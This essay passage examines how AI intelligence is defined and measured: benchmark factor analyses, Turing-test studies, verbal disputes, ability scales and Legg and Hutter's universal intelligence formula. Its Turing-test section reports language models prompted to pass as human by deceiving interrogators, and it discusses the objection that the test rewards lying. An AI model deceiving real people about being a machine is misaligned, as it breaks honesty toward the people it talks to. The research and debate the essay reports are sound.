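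The last row provides little support for this. Krakauer says that four models are too few for a significance test. Four models also can't vary in more than three independent directions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks were unrelated. He relies more on the core set of five benchmarks, where that component's share fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, with seven models in each, which is better but still a small sample. The share could also fall without models having specialised. As models approach full marks on the easier benchmarks, the remaining differences between them are small and partly due to luck, which weakens the correlations.

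Studies with more recent or larger samples still find one large factor. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a public leaderboard from July 2026 that had complete scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 model configurations (a configuration is a model at one setting of reasoning effort). The first component accounted for 79% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and attributed 75% of the variance to a single factor. The paper presents this result partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

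Zhu also ran a test closer to Regnault's, in which he hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the others. For four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, a simple average of the other scores predicted 77% of the variance between models. Using three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%, but the advantage disappeared with some other prediction methods. A buyer who knew only a model's average on the other benchmarks could therefore make a good guess at its score on a work benchmark, without anyone having defined intelligence.

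### What else could produce the factor

A factor can only reflect the tests that went into it. None of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests measured spatial ability, memory span or speed, and their three knowledge tests correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, which is close to counting one test three times. In Krakauer's data, a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge correlated at just 0.04, though that figure comes from few models. A set of tests with more pairs like that would have had a much weaker general factor.

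The choice of models also affects the result. Zhu's main analysis extracted three factors, and the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks had in common. When he kept only one configuration of each model, the figure rose to 90%.

Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. Zhu reports that Ryan Burnell and three co-authors found three factors in 29 models, while Aviya Maimon and four co-authors found eight in 60. He attributes part of the difference to the rule for deciding when to stop counting. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and colleagues fit a single number to each model's ability and find that it predicts benchmark scores well. They accept that one number can't fully describe a model's ability, and mention an analysis by Burnham that found a second component, "Claudiness", the tendency of Anthropic's Claude models to be strong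 at coding and weak at vision and mathematics.

Whether language models appear to have one general ability or two can depend on how their scores are scaled. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 19 tasks from another leaderboard and found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. When he rescaled the scores to allow for their rising along an S-shaped curve, with little change near the bottom and top, he found two large factors instead, accounting for 41% and 37%.

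Progress over time could also produce these correlations. A model from 2025 beats a model from 2020 at nearly everything, so a sample that includes both will have strong correlations even if the abilities are unconnected. Researchers can check this by calculating how much better or worse each model did than expected for its release date, then correlating those differences. When Krakauer did this, the share of variance explained by the first component on his core set fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's main analysis, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range includes no fall. Kearns made a similar correction for model size, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Progress and size therefore produce some of the pattern, but much of it remains after these corrections.

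The remaining correlation could still have a cause that has little to do with intelligence. Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Shared text alone would not produce the correlation, because models that had learned exactly the same things would have no differences to correlate. But a laboratory with a bigger budget can give its model more of everything, including law, arithmetic and code, and the scores then rise together. Expensive houses similarly tend to have better kitchens and newer roofs, though the kitchen and the roof share no mechanism. Correcting for the release date doesn't remove this effect, because models released in the same month can have very different budgets.

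Even a real general factor would not show how capable the systems are, which many people want to know. If every model in a sample lost ten marks on every test, all the correlations would stay the same. Krakauer turns his first component into a score from 0 to 100, but 0 is the weakest of his 19 models and 100 the strongest. Gignac and Szodorai accept this consequence and describe AGI as a reflection of the variance that AI systems' performances share, so a collection of weak systems could have it. That is a coherent use of the term, but it doesn't help someone asking whether a machine can match a person. To answer that, the tester needs an outside standard, such as the well-educated adult Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors chose for their score across ten abilities.

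### Whether temperature is a fair comparison

The people who developed thermometers had some idea of what they were measuring, though they lacked a theoretical definition of it. They began with the difference between hot and cold, which anyone can feel, and Regnault assumed that a body has only one temperature at a time. So the example counts against the claim that researchers need an exact definition before they start, but not against the milder demand that testers state their assumptions.

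Thermometers also had an advantage that tests of intelligence may lack. In the table of the three liquids, the readings all rise together, so the thermometers differed on how much hotter one thing was than another, but hardly ever on which was hotter. (Water is an exception near freezing, because it shrinks as it warms to about 4°C.) Definitions of intelligence can produce different rankings, as the ones based on performance and on improvement did for Programs A and B. All the AI studies above correlate measures of performance with each other, so even a factor that explained 100% of the variance would not show which models learn fastest.

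Another difference from thermometry is that developers know the popular benchmarks and try to do well on them. Krakauer says psychological testing doesn't have this feedback loop. Agreement between air thermometers was good evidence because there was no obvious reason for them to agree unless they were measuring something real. Benchmark scores could also agree because developers worked on all the benchmarks at once.

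Psychologists can partly answer such worries by comparing test scores with how people do at school and at work. Most of the AI studies can't yet make a comparison like this. Zhu's prediction test is impressive, but it predicts another column of the same leaderboard, and he says this leaves open how well the models would do on real professional tasks.

A more basic doubt is whether intelligence comes in amounts at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes Joel Michell's charge that psychologists have presupposed that the attributes they study are quantities, without seriously testing it. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied that some statistical models provide a test. The psychologist supposes that the attribute is a quantity, works out what pattern of right and wrong answers this would produce, and then checks whether people's answers fit.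 A good fit indirectly supports the supposition, but it doesn't show which attribute the test measures, so the psychologist still has to find that out some other way.

Temperature is also an example chosen because it turned out well. Chen quotes Carnap on psychologists who defined a quantity by an exact description of tests and expected to find laws connecting it with other things. They found none and eventually dropped the concept.

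## The case for asking a different question

Some researchers would replace the question of whether a machine is intelligent with one that a test can answer. They agree with people who want a definition first that the original question is too vague, but they don't expect a definition to make it clear enough. The mathematician Alan Turing took this approach in 1950. He declined to give a definition, but many people have since treated his replacement question as one.

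### Turing's replacement

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" and accepted that he would normally have to define "machine" and "think". But if the definitions followed ordinary usage, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a closely related one that he could state less ambiguously.

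Turing's new question is about a game for three people. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. She can say that she is the woman, but this doesn't help because the man can write the same thing. Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. The machine is therefore judged against the man's success at pretending. Most people now play a simpler version, in which the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

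Turing liked the game because it separated a person's intellectual abilities from their physical ones. Messages are typed, so a machine isn't penalized for not looking human. The interrogator can ask about almost anything, and Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer to the sum comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by 100. Turing doesn't mention the error, but he does say that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. To pass as a man, a machine would have to avoid answering too quickly and accurately.

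He also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Some people have turned this into a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30% of interrogators. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the figures were part of a forecast about computers around the year 2000, not part of the criterion.

Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But he admitted he couldn't abandon it altogether, because people would disagree about whether his game was a suitable substitute.

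Many later readers took the game as an operational definition, on which being intelligent just means passing the test. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, points out that this makes the test infallible by definition. Nobody could sensibly ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether an intelligent machine had failed for some irrelevant reason. Turing can't be blamed for this reading, because he wrote that he was proposing the game "instead of attempting such a definition".

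### Machines that pass

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Participants took turns as interrogator and as the human witness. They analyzed 1,023 games.

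Some of the language models received only a basic prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that they were human. It also gave them the rules of the game, recent news and other background. Others received a longer prompt with a persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen added ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

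| System and prompt | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A result near 50% could mean that a machine is very convincing or that the interrogators weren't trying. ELIZA's low score counts against the second explanation because it shows that these interrogators could usually spot a weak machine. Interrogators in both groups also picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real people more often than chance would explain.

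Five minutes is short, and the median game had only eight messages. Jones and Bergen therefore ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. GPT-5 won 59% of its games with the same persona, LLaMa won 56%, and ELIZA won 17%.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail in Finnish because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal written language. They preregistered this prediction and ran 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2, without a time limit. Seventeen judges correctly picked the human, 16 picked the model and three were undecided, so the model passed by the preregistered criterion. But 36 games can't establish much. By a rough calculation from their figures, judges who would be right about two-thirds of the time in the long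 run could have produced this result.

The Finnish study made an important change by having ChatGPT write its own role. In San Diego the researchers had written the persona, and Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able "to figure out what it would take". Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT the description of the experiment that human players received and added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. The newer model could apparently work out much of what the older ones had needed people to tell them.

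### Why passing settled so little

Jones and Bergen's own figures make it hard to treat the win rate as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games with the basic prompt and 73% when the prompt also gave it the persona of a shy young person. The model was the same, and nobody thinks the persona doubled its intelligence. GPT-4o can write computer programs, while ELIZA picks out words such as "father" and replies with a stock question, yet GPT-4o won no more often than ELIZA. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

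The interrogators also showed little interest in the abilities Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned language style. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human. In Finland, judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right, largely because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, but the model could write it too.

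Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a model without any might say it was an AI. They also argue that superficial tricks can't explain all the models' success, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person whom the interrogator was questioning at the same time. These are good reasons to say that the models passed. But Jones and Bergen accept that the test may measure humanlikeness instead of intelligence. More exactly, it measures how well a machine fits the interrogator's idea of a person, which is how GPT-4.5 could do better than actual people.

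Another objection is that the test rewards deception. Jones himself told UC San Diego that it was "a game about lying for the models". Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, asks why the ability to deceive should have anything to do with intelligence. An intelligent machine that always told the truth about itself would fail the test. Pantsar doubts that Turing regarded deception as a mark of intelligence and thinks it came from the game's design. The original version was at least fair, because the machine and the man both had to pretend to be something they were not, whereas in the modern version only the machine does.

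Pantsar would instead place an AI system in an existing community, such as one whose members regularly talk online, and see whether they ever identify it as a machine. Its developers should not have built it to pass this test. This approach removes the artificial contest, and experts in a field could judge the system by its contributions to that field. But a system that openly said it was a machine would presumably still fail, so some of the original difficulty remains.

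Block's objection would apply even to a perfect version of the test. He assumes that we can say what makes a reply sensible, and that a machine always gives sensible replies, whatever anyone types. He then describes a machine that does this without any intelligence:

1. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
2. A huge team of programmers lists all of those in which one side's replies are sensible.
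3. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next sentence from it.
4. When the interrogator answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and put it on the list. Block's example is a more careful version of the look-up table that Maudlin described on Daily Nous. Block allows that a machine would have intelligence of its own if programmers gave it general methods for learning and solving problems, so his argument doesn't depend on the claim that anything people have programmed lacks it.

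Nobody could build the list. Someone typing 40 words a minute from a vocabulary of 10,000 could produce about 10 to the power of 9,600 different hour-long strings. Most would be nonsense, but the rest would still be far too many to store. A real chatbot that talks sensibly for an hour must therefore be doing something other than looking up its replies in such a list. This makes passing better evidence of intelligence than Block's example at first suggests. The example still refutes the claim that passing and being intelligent are the same thing, because the machine only has to be conceivable to refute it.

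Block considers the objection that he has merely redefined "intelligent" by making it depend on what happens inside a system. He answers with the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that the grandmasters are really playing each other. Anyone who finds this out stops taking the games as evidence of Jones's skill. Block concludes that our ordinary idea of intelligence already allows for misleading performances. He seems right about ordinary usage, but someone could understand exactly how his machine works and still prefer to call it intelligent, and it isn't obvious what that person and Block would then be disagreeing about.

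### Barring the disputed word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. He offers a way to identify such disputes, using an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about, so their dispute was verbal.

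It can be hard to say what one means by a word, so his test doesn't ask for definitions. Instead, the people arguing stop using the disputed word and look for a remaining disagreement. That disagreement must not be about words, and it must be part of the original dispute, so that settling it would also settle the original for reasonable people. If they find one, the original dispute is at least partly about the world; otherwise, it was probably verbal. The exception is a word so basic that no others can express the disagreement. For example, people whose only moral word was "good" could have a real moral disagreement and be unable to state it without that word.

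Suppose Ines says that a chatbot is intelligent and Omar says that it isn't, although they agree on everything it can and can't do. They then stop using "intelligent" and similar words such as "smart" and "thinks". Omar might now say that the chatbot finds its answers by matching questions to stored text, while Ines believes it works them out by general methods. This is a real disagreement about how the chatbot works, and researchers can investigate it. Or Omar might say that the chatbot has no conscious experience. "Intelligent" was a poor word for that disagreement, which is also real but much harder to investigate.

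Ines and Omar might also find that they have no disagreement left. Perhaps Ines calls the chatbot intelligent because it can answer questions on so many subjects, and Omar disagrees because it doesn't learn from its mistakes. Chalmers suggests giving each meaning its own label. Ines and Omar can then agree that the chatbot is highly intelligent₁ (in the range of its answers) and barely intelligent₂ (in how it learns). The same labels would end the argument about Programs A and B, one of which scored higher while the other improved faster.

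Ines could insist that they still disagree about whether *real* intelligence is the first kind or the second. Chalmers replies that a survey of how people use the word could show which meaning is more common, but that nothing else about the chatbot depends on the answer. Turing had already called it absurd to find out whether machines think by taking a Gallup poll on how people use "think".

A real dispute of this kind began in 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in an early version of a leading language model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) says that people largely agreed about what the model had done but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence. That sounds verbal, but Chalmers's test has to be applied to particular people, because one critic of the "sparks" paper could have objected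 to the word and another to how the model produced its answers.

Words can still matter under this test. Chalmers gives the examples of "murder" in a law and "torture" in a political debate, where a great deal depends on what the word covers even if everyone agrees about what happened. "Intelligent" is a compliment as well as a description, and some people will want to withhold it for that reason. But a researcher who only wants to know what a system is like can usually do without the word.

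### Measuring named abilities

Chalmers would replace questions of the form "What is X?" with questions about what we want X to do for us. An employer who asks whether a system is intelligent may want to know whether it can handle a customer's complaint without supervision. A teacher may want to know whether it can explain fractions to a nine-year-old. Each can test for that ability directly, and a system may pass one test and fail the other.

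*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* applies similar reasoning to the aims of the whole field. A north-star goal is one that guides a whole field, and for many AI researchers it is now human-level intelligence. The paper describes six "traps" that make it harder to set good research goals, and argues that talk of AGI worsens all of them. It recommends many specific goals and asks who gets to choose them. If the field wants one unifying goal, the paper suggests supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is hardly more precise than AGI, but it directs attention to what the systems are for.

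Hanna and Bender (2025) are much harsher in *The Myth of AGI*, calling AGI a vague term that executives use to attract money and avoid accountability. If they are right, a precise definition would not help much, because the vagueness is useful to the people who rely on it. But their argument is about how people use the term, and how capable the systems are would remain an open question even if people stopped using it.

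METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a measure that doesn't use the word "intelligence". Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to an AI system. They estimate the task length, in human working time, at which the system has a 50% chance of success. If a system completes nearly all the tasks that take people ten minutes, half of those that take two hours, and very few of those that take a day, its score is two hours, regardless of how long the system itself takes.

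The unit is easy to understand, and the scale has no top mark, although testers have to keep finding longer tasks. But the score depends on which people METR times, since someone who knows a program well may fix it in a tenth of the time a newcomer needs. It also depends on the required success rate, which METR sets at one half. A company that needs a system to succeed nine times out of ten would get a shorter task length from the same results.

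A single length doesn't show why a system fails. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates what each task demands in order to explain failures. Its 18 rubrics are written guides for rating how much a task requires a particular ability or kind of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, verbal expression or knowledge of the natural sciences. In *Scales++* (2025), the language model GPT-4o rates every task from 0 to 5 on 16 of these rubrics. A question about the boiling point of mercury might get a 2 for scientific knowledge and a 0 for spatial reasoning, while a puzzle about folding paper might get the reverse.

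Comparing these ratings with a system's successes and failures gives a profile of its abilities. A system that answers difficult science questions but fails paper-folding puzzles that need no special knowledge is probably weak at spatial reasoning. The ratings can also show that a supposed test of reasoning mostly requires knowledge, a threat to construct validity that Burnell and colleagues described.

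Unlike Krakauer's scores, the resulting levels don't depend on which other systems are in the sample, because they are based on task difficulty. The ratings can also predict whether a system will succeed at a task it hasn't tried, even one from a different benchmark. Such a prediction is probably more useful to someone deciding whether to use the system than a judgment of its intelligence.

### Whether the problem of definition returns

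Critics can reply that these proposals only move the problem of defining intelligence to the choice of what to test. Someone had to decide that spatial reasoning belonged among the scales and physical strength didn't, presumably based on some idea of what intelligence includes. Turing made a similar choice when he hid the players' bodies. He wanted to test intellectual abilities, and he couldn't have separated them from physical ones without some view of what thinking involves.

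The names of the abilities are also open to dispute. *Scales++* lists "logical reasoning" and "critical thinking processes" separately, and two careful people could easily disagree about which one a task requires. The rubrics are meant to settle such cases, but a rubric for identifying logical reasoning is a working definition of it. GPT-4o can rate tasks quickly with the rubric, but its ratings can't show that the rubric describes the ability well.

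Chalmers concedes that people have to describe in words what they want something to do, and that they can argue about those words too. He answers that the new words are usually less contested than the old one, and that people can repeat the process when they aren't. This seems right for the ability scales. Two people who disagree about what "spatial reasoning" means can still agree that a system failed the paper-folding puzzle, and neither has to accept that the 18 scales add up to intelligence.

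Combining the scales into one score would again require something like a definition of intelligence. Suppose one system reaches level 5 in logical reasoning and level 1 in understanding other people, and another reaches level 3 in both. Adding the levels gives each system a total of 6, but this assumes that the two abilities matter equally and that every step on a scale is worth the same. A mathematician might prefer the first system and a hospital the second, and both could be right about what they need. To say which system is more intelligent overall, someone would have to decide how much weight each ability gets, because the profiles don't determine that.

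## Intelligence as achieving goals in many environments

In 2007 Legg and Hutter proposed a formula to measure intelligence, which they define as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula sets the weight of every task mathematically and applies to any agent, meaning anything that acts, whether a chess program, a rat or a person.

An environment is whatever the agent acts in, such as a maze or a game. On each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number indicating how good the agent's situation is, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins the best strategy is always to guess 1, but if the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess. The agent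 always aims to collect as much reward as possible, but it has to find out what earns reward. A tester can therefore set it almost any task by choosing the environment.

### The formula

Legg and Hutter call an agent's score its universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E.

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is an environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate, provided that the rewards in each never add up to more than 1.
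- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over chance events such as coin tosses.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which is 1/2 for a complexity of 1, 1/4 for 2, 1/8 for 3, and so on.

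The environments in E can't all have the same weight, because E is infinite and the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight to reward agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone taking an intelligence test might have to say what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people say 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58, so 58 fits the evidence too. People who answer 10 are relying on simplicity, and their answer is marked correct.

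Each extra bit halves the weight because a bit has two possible values. Someone who writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit is half as likely to produce a particular 11-bit program as a particular 10-bit one.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The appeal does have a gap, because Occam's razor is advice for an agent that doesn't know what environment it is in. A tester who knows the environment may have good reasons to care more about a complicated one, such as a hospital, than about a simple one.

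Specialised systems score poorly under these weights. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, earns a great deal of reward at chess but almost none anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations, because the table helps somewhat in a huge number of environments. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, gets the highest possible score.

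### Dependence on the reference machine

A toy case with only three environments shows how the sum works.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Second | 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Third | 3 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Agent A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.4875. Agent B scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.125 × 0.7 = 0.4625. B does far better in two of the three environments, but A is slightly more intelligent by this measure because the first environment has more weight than the other two together.

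But complexity depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Suppose a different machine reverses the complexities, so that the first environment has complexity 3 and the third has complexity 1. A's score falls to 0.1875 and B's rises to 0.575. By this measure, B is now about three times as intelligent as A, although neither agent has changed.

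Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Any reference machine can run another's programs if it has an interpreter, so switching machines changes a complexity by no more than the length of an interpreter. A difference of 100 bits hardly matters for the complexity of a long book, but it matters more here because complexity is an exponent in the formula. In the toy case, a change of two bits multiplied or divided a weight by four, and ten bits would change it by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, but they had no proof.

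Hutter later showed with Leike, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. They describe an environment in which one first action brings full reward for ever and the other brings none. A tester could choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. An agent that happened to start with the right action would then score above 0.999, and one that didn't would score below 0.001, however well it played afterwards. With constructions like this, Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI can score close to the minimum, and that any strategy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

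Nobody would choose such a machine by accident, and Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. They discuss Markus Müller's attempt to identify natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, but the mathematics turned out to have no solution. Another idea is to allow only machines that can imitate some standard machine using a short interpreter, but then someone has to choose the standard machine.

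So the tester still has to decide how much each task counts, and does this by choosing the formula's reference machine. This is better than leaving the weights unstated, because anyone who knows the machine knows which weights the tester used.

### Why nobody can compute the score

Even with an agreed reference machine, there is no general way to compute K. A tester could try every program, starting with the shortest, until one produces a description of the environment, but some programs run for ever, and no method can identify all of them in advance. Suppose a 50-bit program produces the description, while a 40-bit program has been running for a year without finishing. The 40-bit program might eventually produce the same description, or it might never finish, so the tester knows that K is at most 50 but may never find out whether it is less.

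Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, not a test, and they compare it with the definition of randomness. Roughly, an infinite sequence is random if it has no regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so statisticians check for many. If they defined randomness as passing those particular checks, someone could construct a sequence that followed a pattern and still passed. Defining intelligence as success on particular benchmarks would have the same weakness.

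### Practical approximations

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoided computing K by generating programs at random, running each one as an environment, and averaging the agent's rewards. Short programs come up more often by exactly the factor that the formula requires, so a plain average gives each environment about the right weight. The weight is approximate because every program that produces an environment adds to it, not just the shortest. Their reference machine used a programming language with eight commands. They discarded any program that took too long to respond, and ran each remaining program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

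Legg and Veness tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 programs. When the agents had 100,000 turns in each environment, their scores were in the expected order, from random action at the bottom to a practical approximation of AIXI at the top. With fewer turns, the approximation of AIXI no longer came first, apparently because it builds a complicated model of its environment that takes time to learn. The ranking therefore depended on how long the agents had to learn, as it did for the two programs that differed in performance and improvement. Small changes to the reference machine made little difference, but Legg and Veness never tried a substantially different one and accept that they provided only one data point.

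In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed a test for animals and people as well as machines. It adjusts to the agent's level, and the tester can stop it at any time and get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. They thought random environments would often be useless. A good environment has to reveal differences between agents, respond immediately, and not favour agents by luck. They also gave complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter had.

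In *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, Insa Cabrera (2011) gave a prototype test to people and to Q-learning, a simple method by which a program learns how much reward each action tends to bring in each situation. One aim was to check that the difference in scores matched the real difference in intelligence. It did not, since people did no better than Q-learning, according to Legg and Veness. They suspected that this was because the environments had at most nine states and simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) also concluded that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly".

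That seems right, but the researchers rejected the test because they already knew that people are more intelligent than a simple learning program. Legg and Veness likewise thought their own scores were sensible because the agents they expected to be more intelligent had scored higher. Both groups still relied on clear cases, even with a formal definition.

The most recent test of this kind does cover leading language models. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) revived his 1998 C-test, in which people or machines continue a sequence of letters. The new version uses a language model as the reference machine. One sequence begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N, the first letters of the symbols for the chemical elements. To rate its difficulty, an automated search looks for the simplest hint, such as "chemical elements", that enables the reference model to continue the sequence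 correctly. The difficulty is the number of bits needed to encode the hint, which is lower the more predictable the hint is to the model, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model processes. Counting tokens as a measure of running time avoids the problem of programs that never finish, but the search may still miss the simplest hint.

Twelve models took the test. With the model Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 51 of the 151 sequences passed all the checks, including a check that no equally simple rule would continue the sequence differently. The correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, so the models failed more often on the sequences rated harder.

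Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with other reference machines, and the order of two real systems reversed, as in the toy case. With difficulty measured using Qwen3-14B, Claude Haiku 4.5's estimated success rate fell to one third at 105 bits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's at 94, so Haiku ranked higher. With a Phi-4 model, the figures were 97 and 125, so Gemini ranked higher. Some of this difference may be due to the sequences, because only 38 passed the checks with Phi-4. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first in both cases, though by only one bit with Phi-4.

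### Arguments for and against the measure

The measure's supporters can point out that it is exact enough to prove things about. Nobody could have proved Leike and Hutter's result about a definition like "the ability to solve hard problems". Unlike an IQ score, the score doesn't depend on which other agents are in the sample, and the formula doesn't mention people. Supporters can also answer critics who think the measure omits something, such as creativity or understanding. If the missing quality would help an agent in some environment that a computer could simulate, the sum already includes that environment. If the quality would never affect what an agent achieves, Legg and Hutter say it isn't relevant to their goal of building powerful and flexible machines.

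Legg and Hutter's definition leaves people out, and they admit that a human might not score very highly on their measure compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. If so, the measure would fail Wang's requirement that a definition stay close to ordinary usage. It would also be less clear that the early test had gone wrong when Q-learning scored about as well as people.

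*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) questions adding up success across environments, because the sum assumes that success in one environment is comparable with success in any other. Someone who thinks that intelligence is several different things has no reason to accept a single total, however the environments are weighted. Legg and Hutter can reply that they set out to measure generality, which requires adding up many kinds of success.

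Critics also object that the formula ignores resources. A machine that looks up every reply, like Block's, can score as highly as one that works its replies out, and because the environment waits for each action, an agent can take a century over every move without lowering its score. Some rival definitions build in limited resources or experience for this reason. Legg and Hutter answer that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. That is a good argument against dividing by brain size, but not against counting time, since no one would call a person bright for answering a simple question after a century.

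Resources can be measured separately. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) relates intelligence to energy use. It calls the original measure "practically uncomputable" and replaces the infinite sum with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks. Someone then has to choose the tasks and their weights, which the original formula was meant to settle.

The reward signal is also open to objection, because people have their own goals and don't receive a numerical reward after each action. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because a tester can't explain a task in words to a rat or to most machines, but can train both by rewarding what they do. They accept that separating the goal from the environment would make the model more accurate, but they combined the two for simplicity.

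This defence works for agents that pursue the reward, but Leike and Hutter describe AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that tries to get as little reward as possible. It gets the lowest possible score, although this is as hard as getting the highest, since either agent could do the other's job if the rewards were reversed. The measure therefore reflects what an agent is trying to do as well as how capable it is, so a brilliant person who found the rewards pointless would score badly.

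Nearly two decades after Legg and Hutter published the formula, no one has used it to rank a leading AI model. Its defenders can say that a definition doesn't have to be a test, and that researchers have now ranked several such models with Hernández-Orallo's exam, which uses closely related mathematics. But that exam consists entirely of sequences, so the models never act on an environment and see what happens, which is central to the definition. Legg and Hutter criticised the original C-test for the same reason.

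It isn't even obvious which agent to score. Legg and Hutter returned to the measure in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report they co-wrote on what might follow human-level AI. The report points out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with the whole process that trains a language model, not with the finished model. For a fair comparison with the finished model, AIXI should first receive the same training data.

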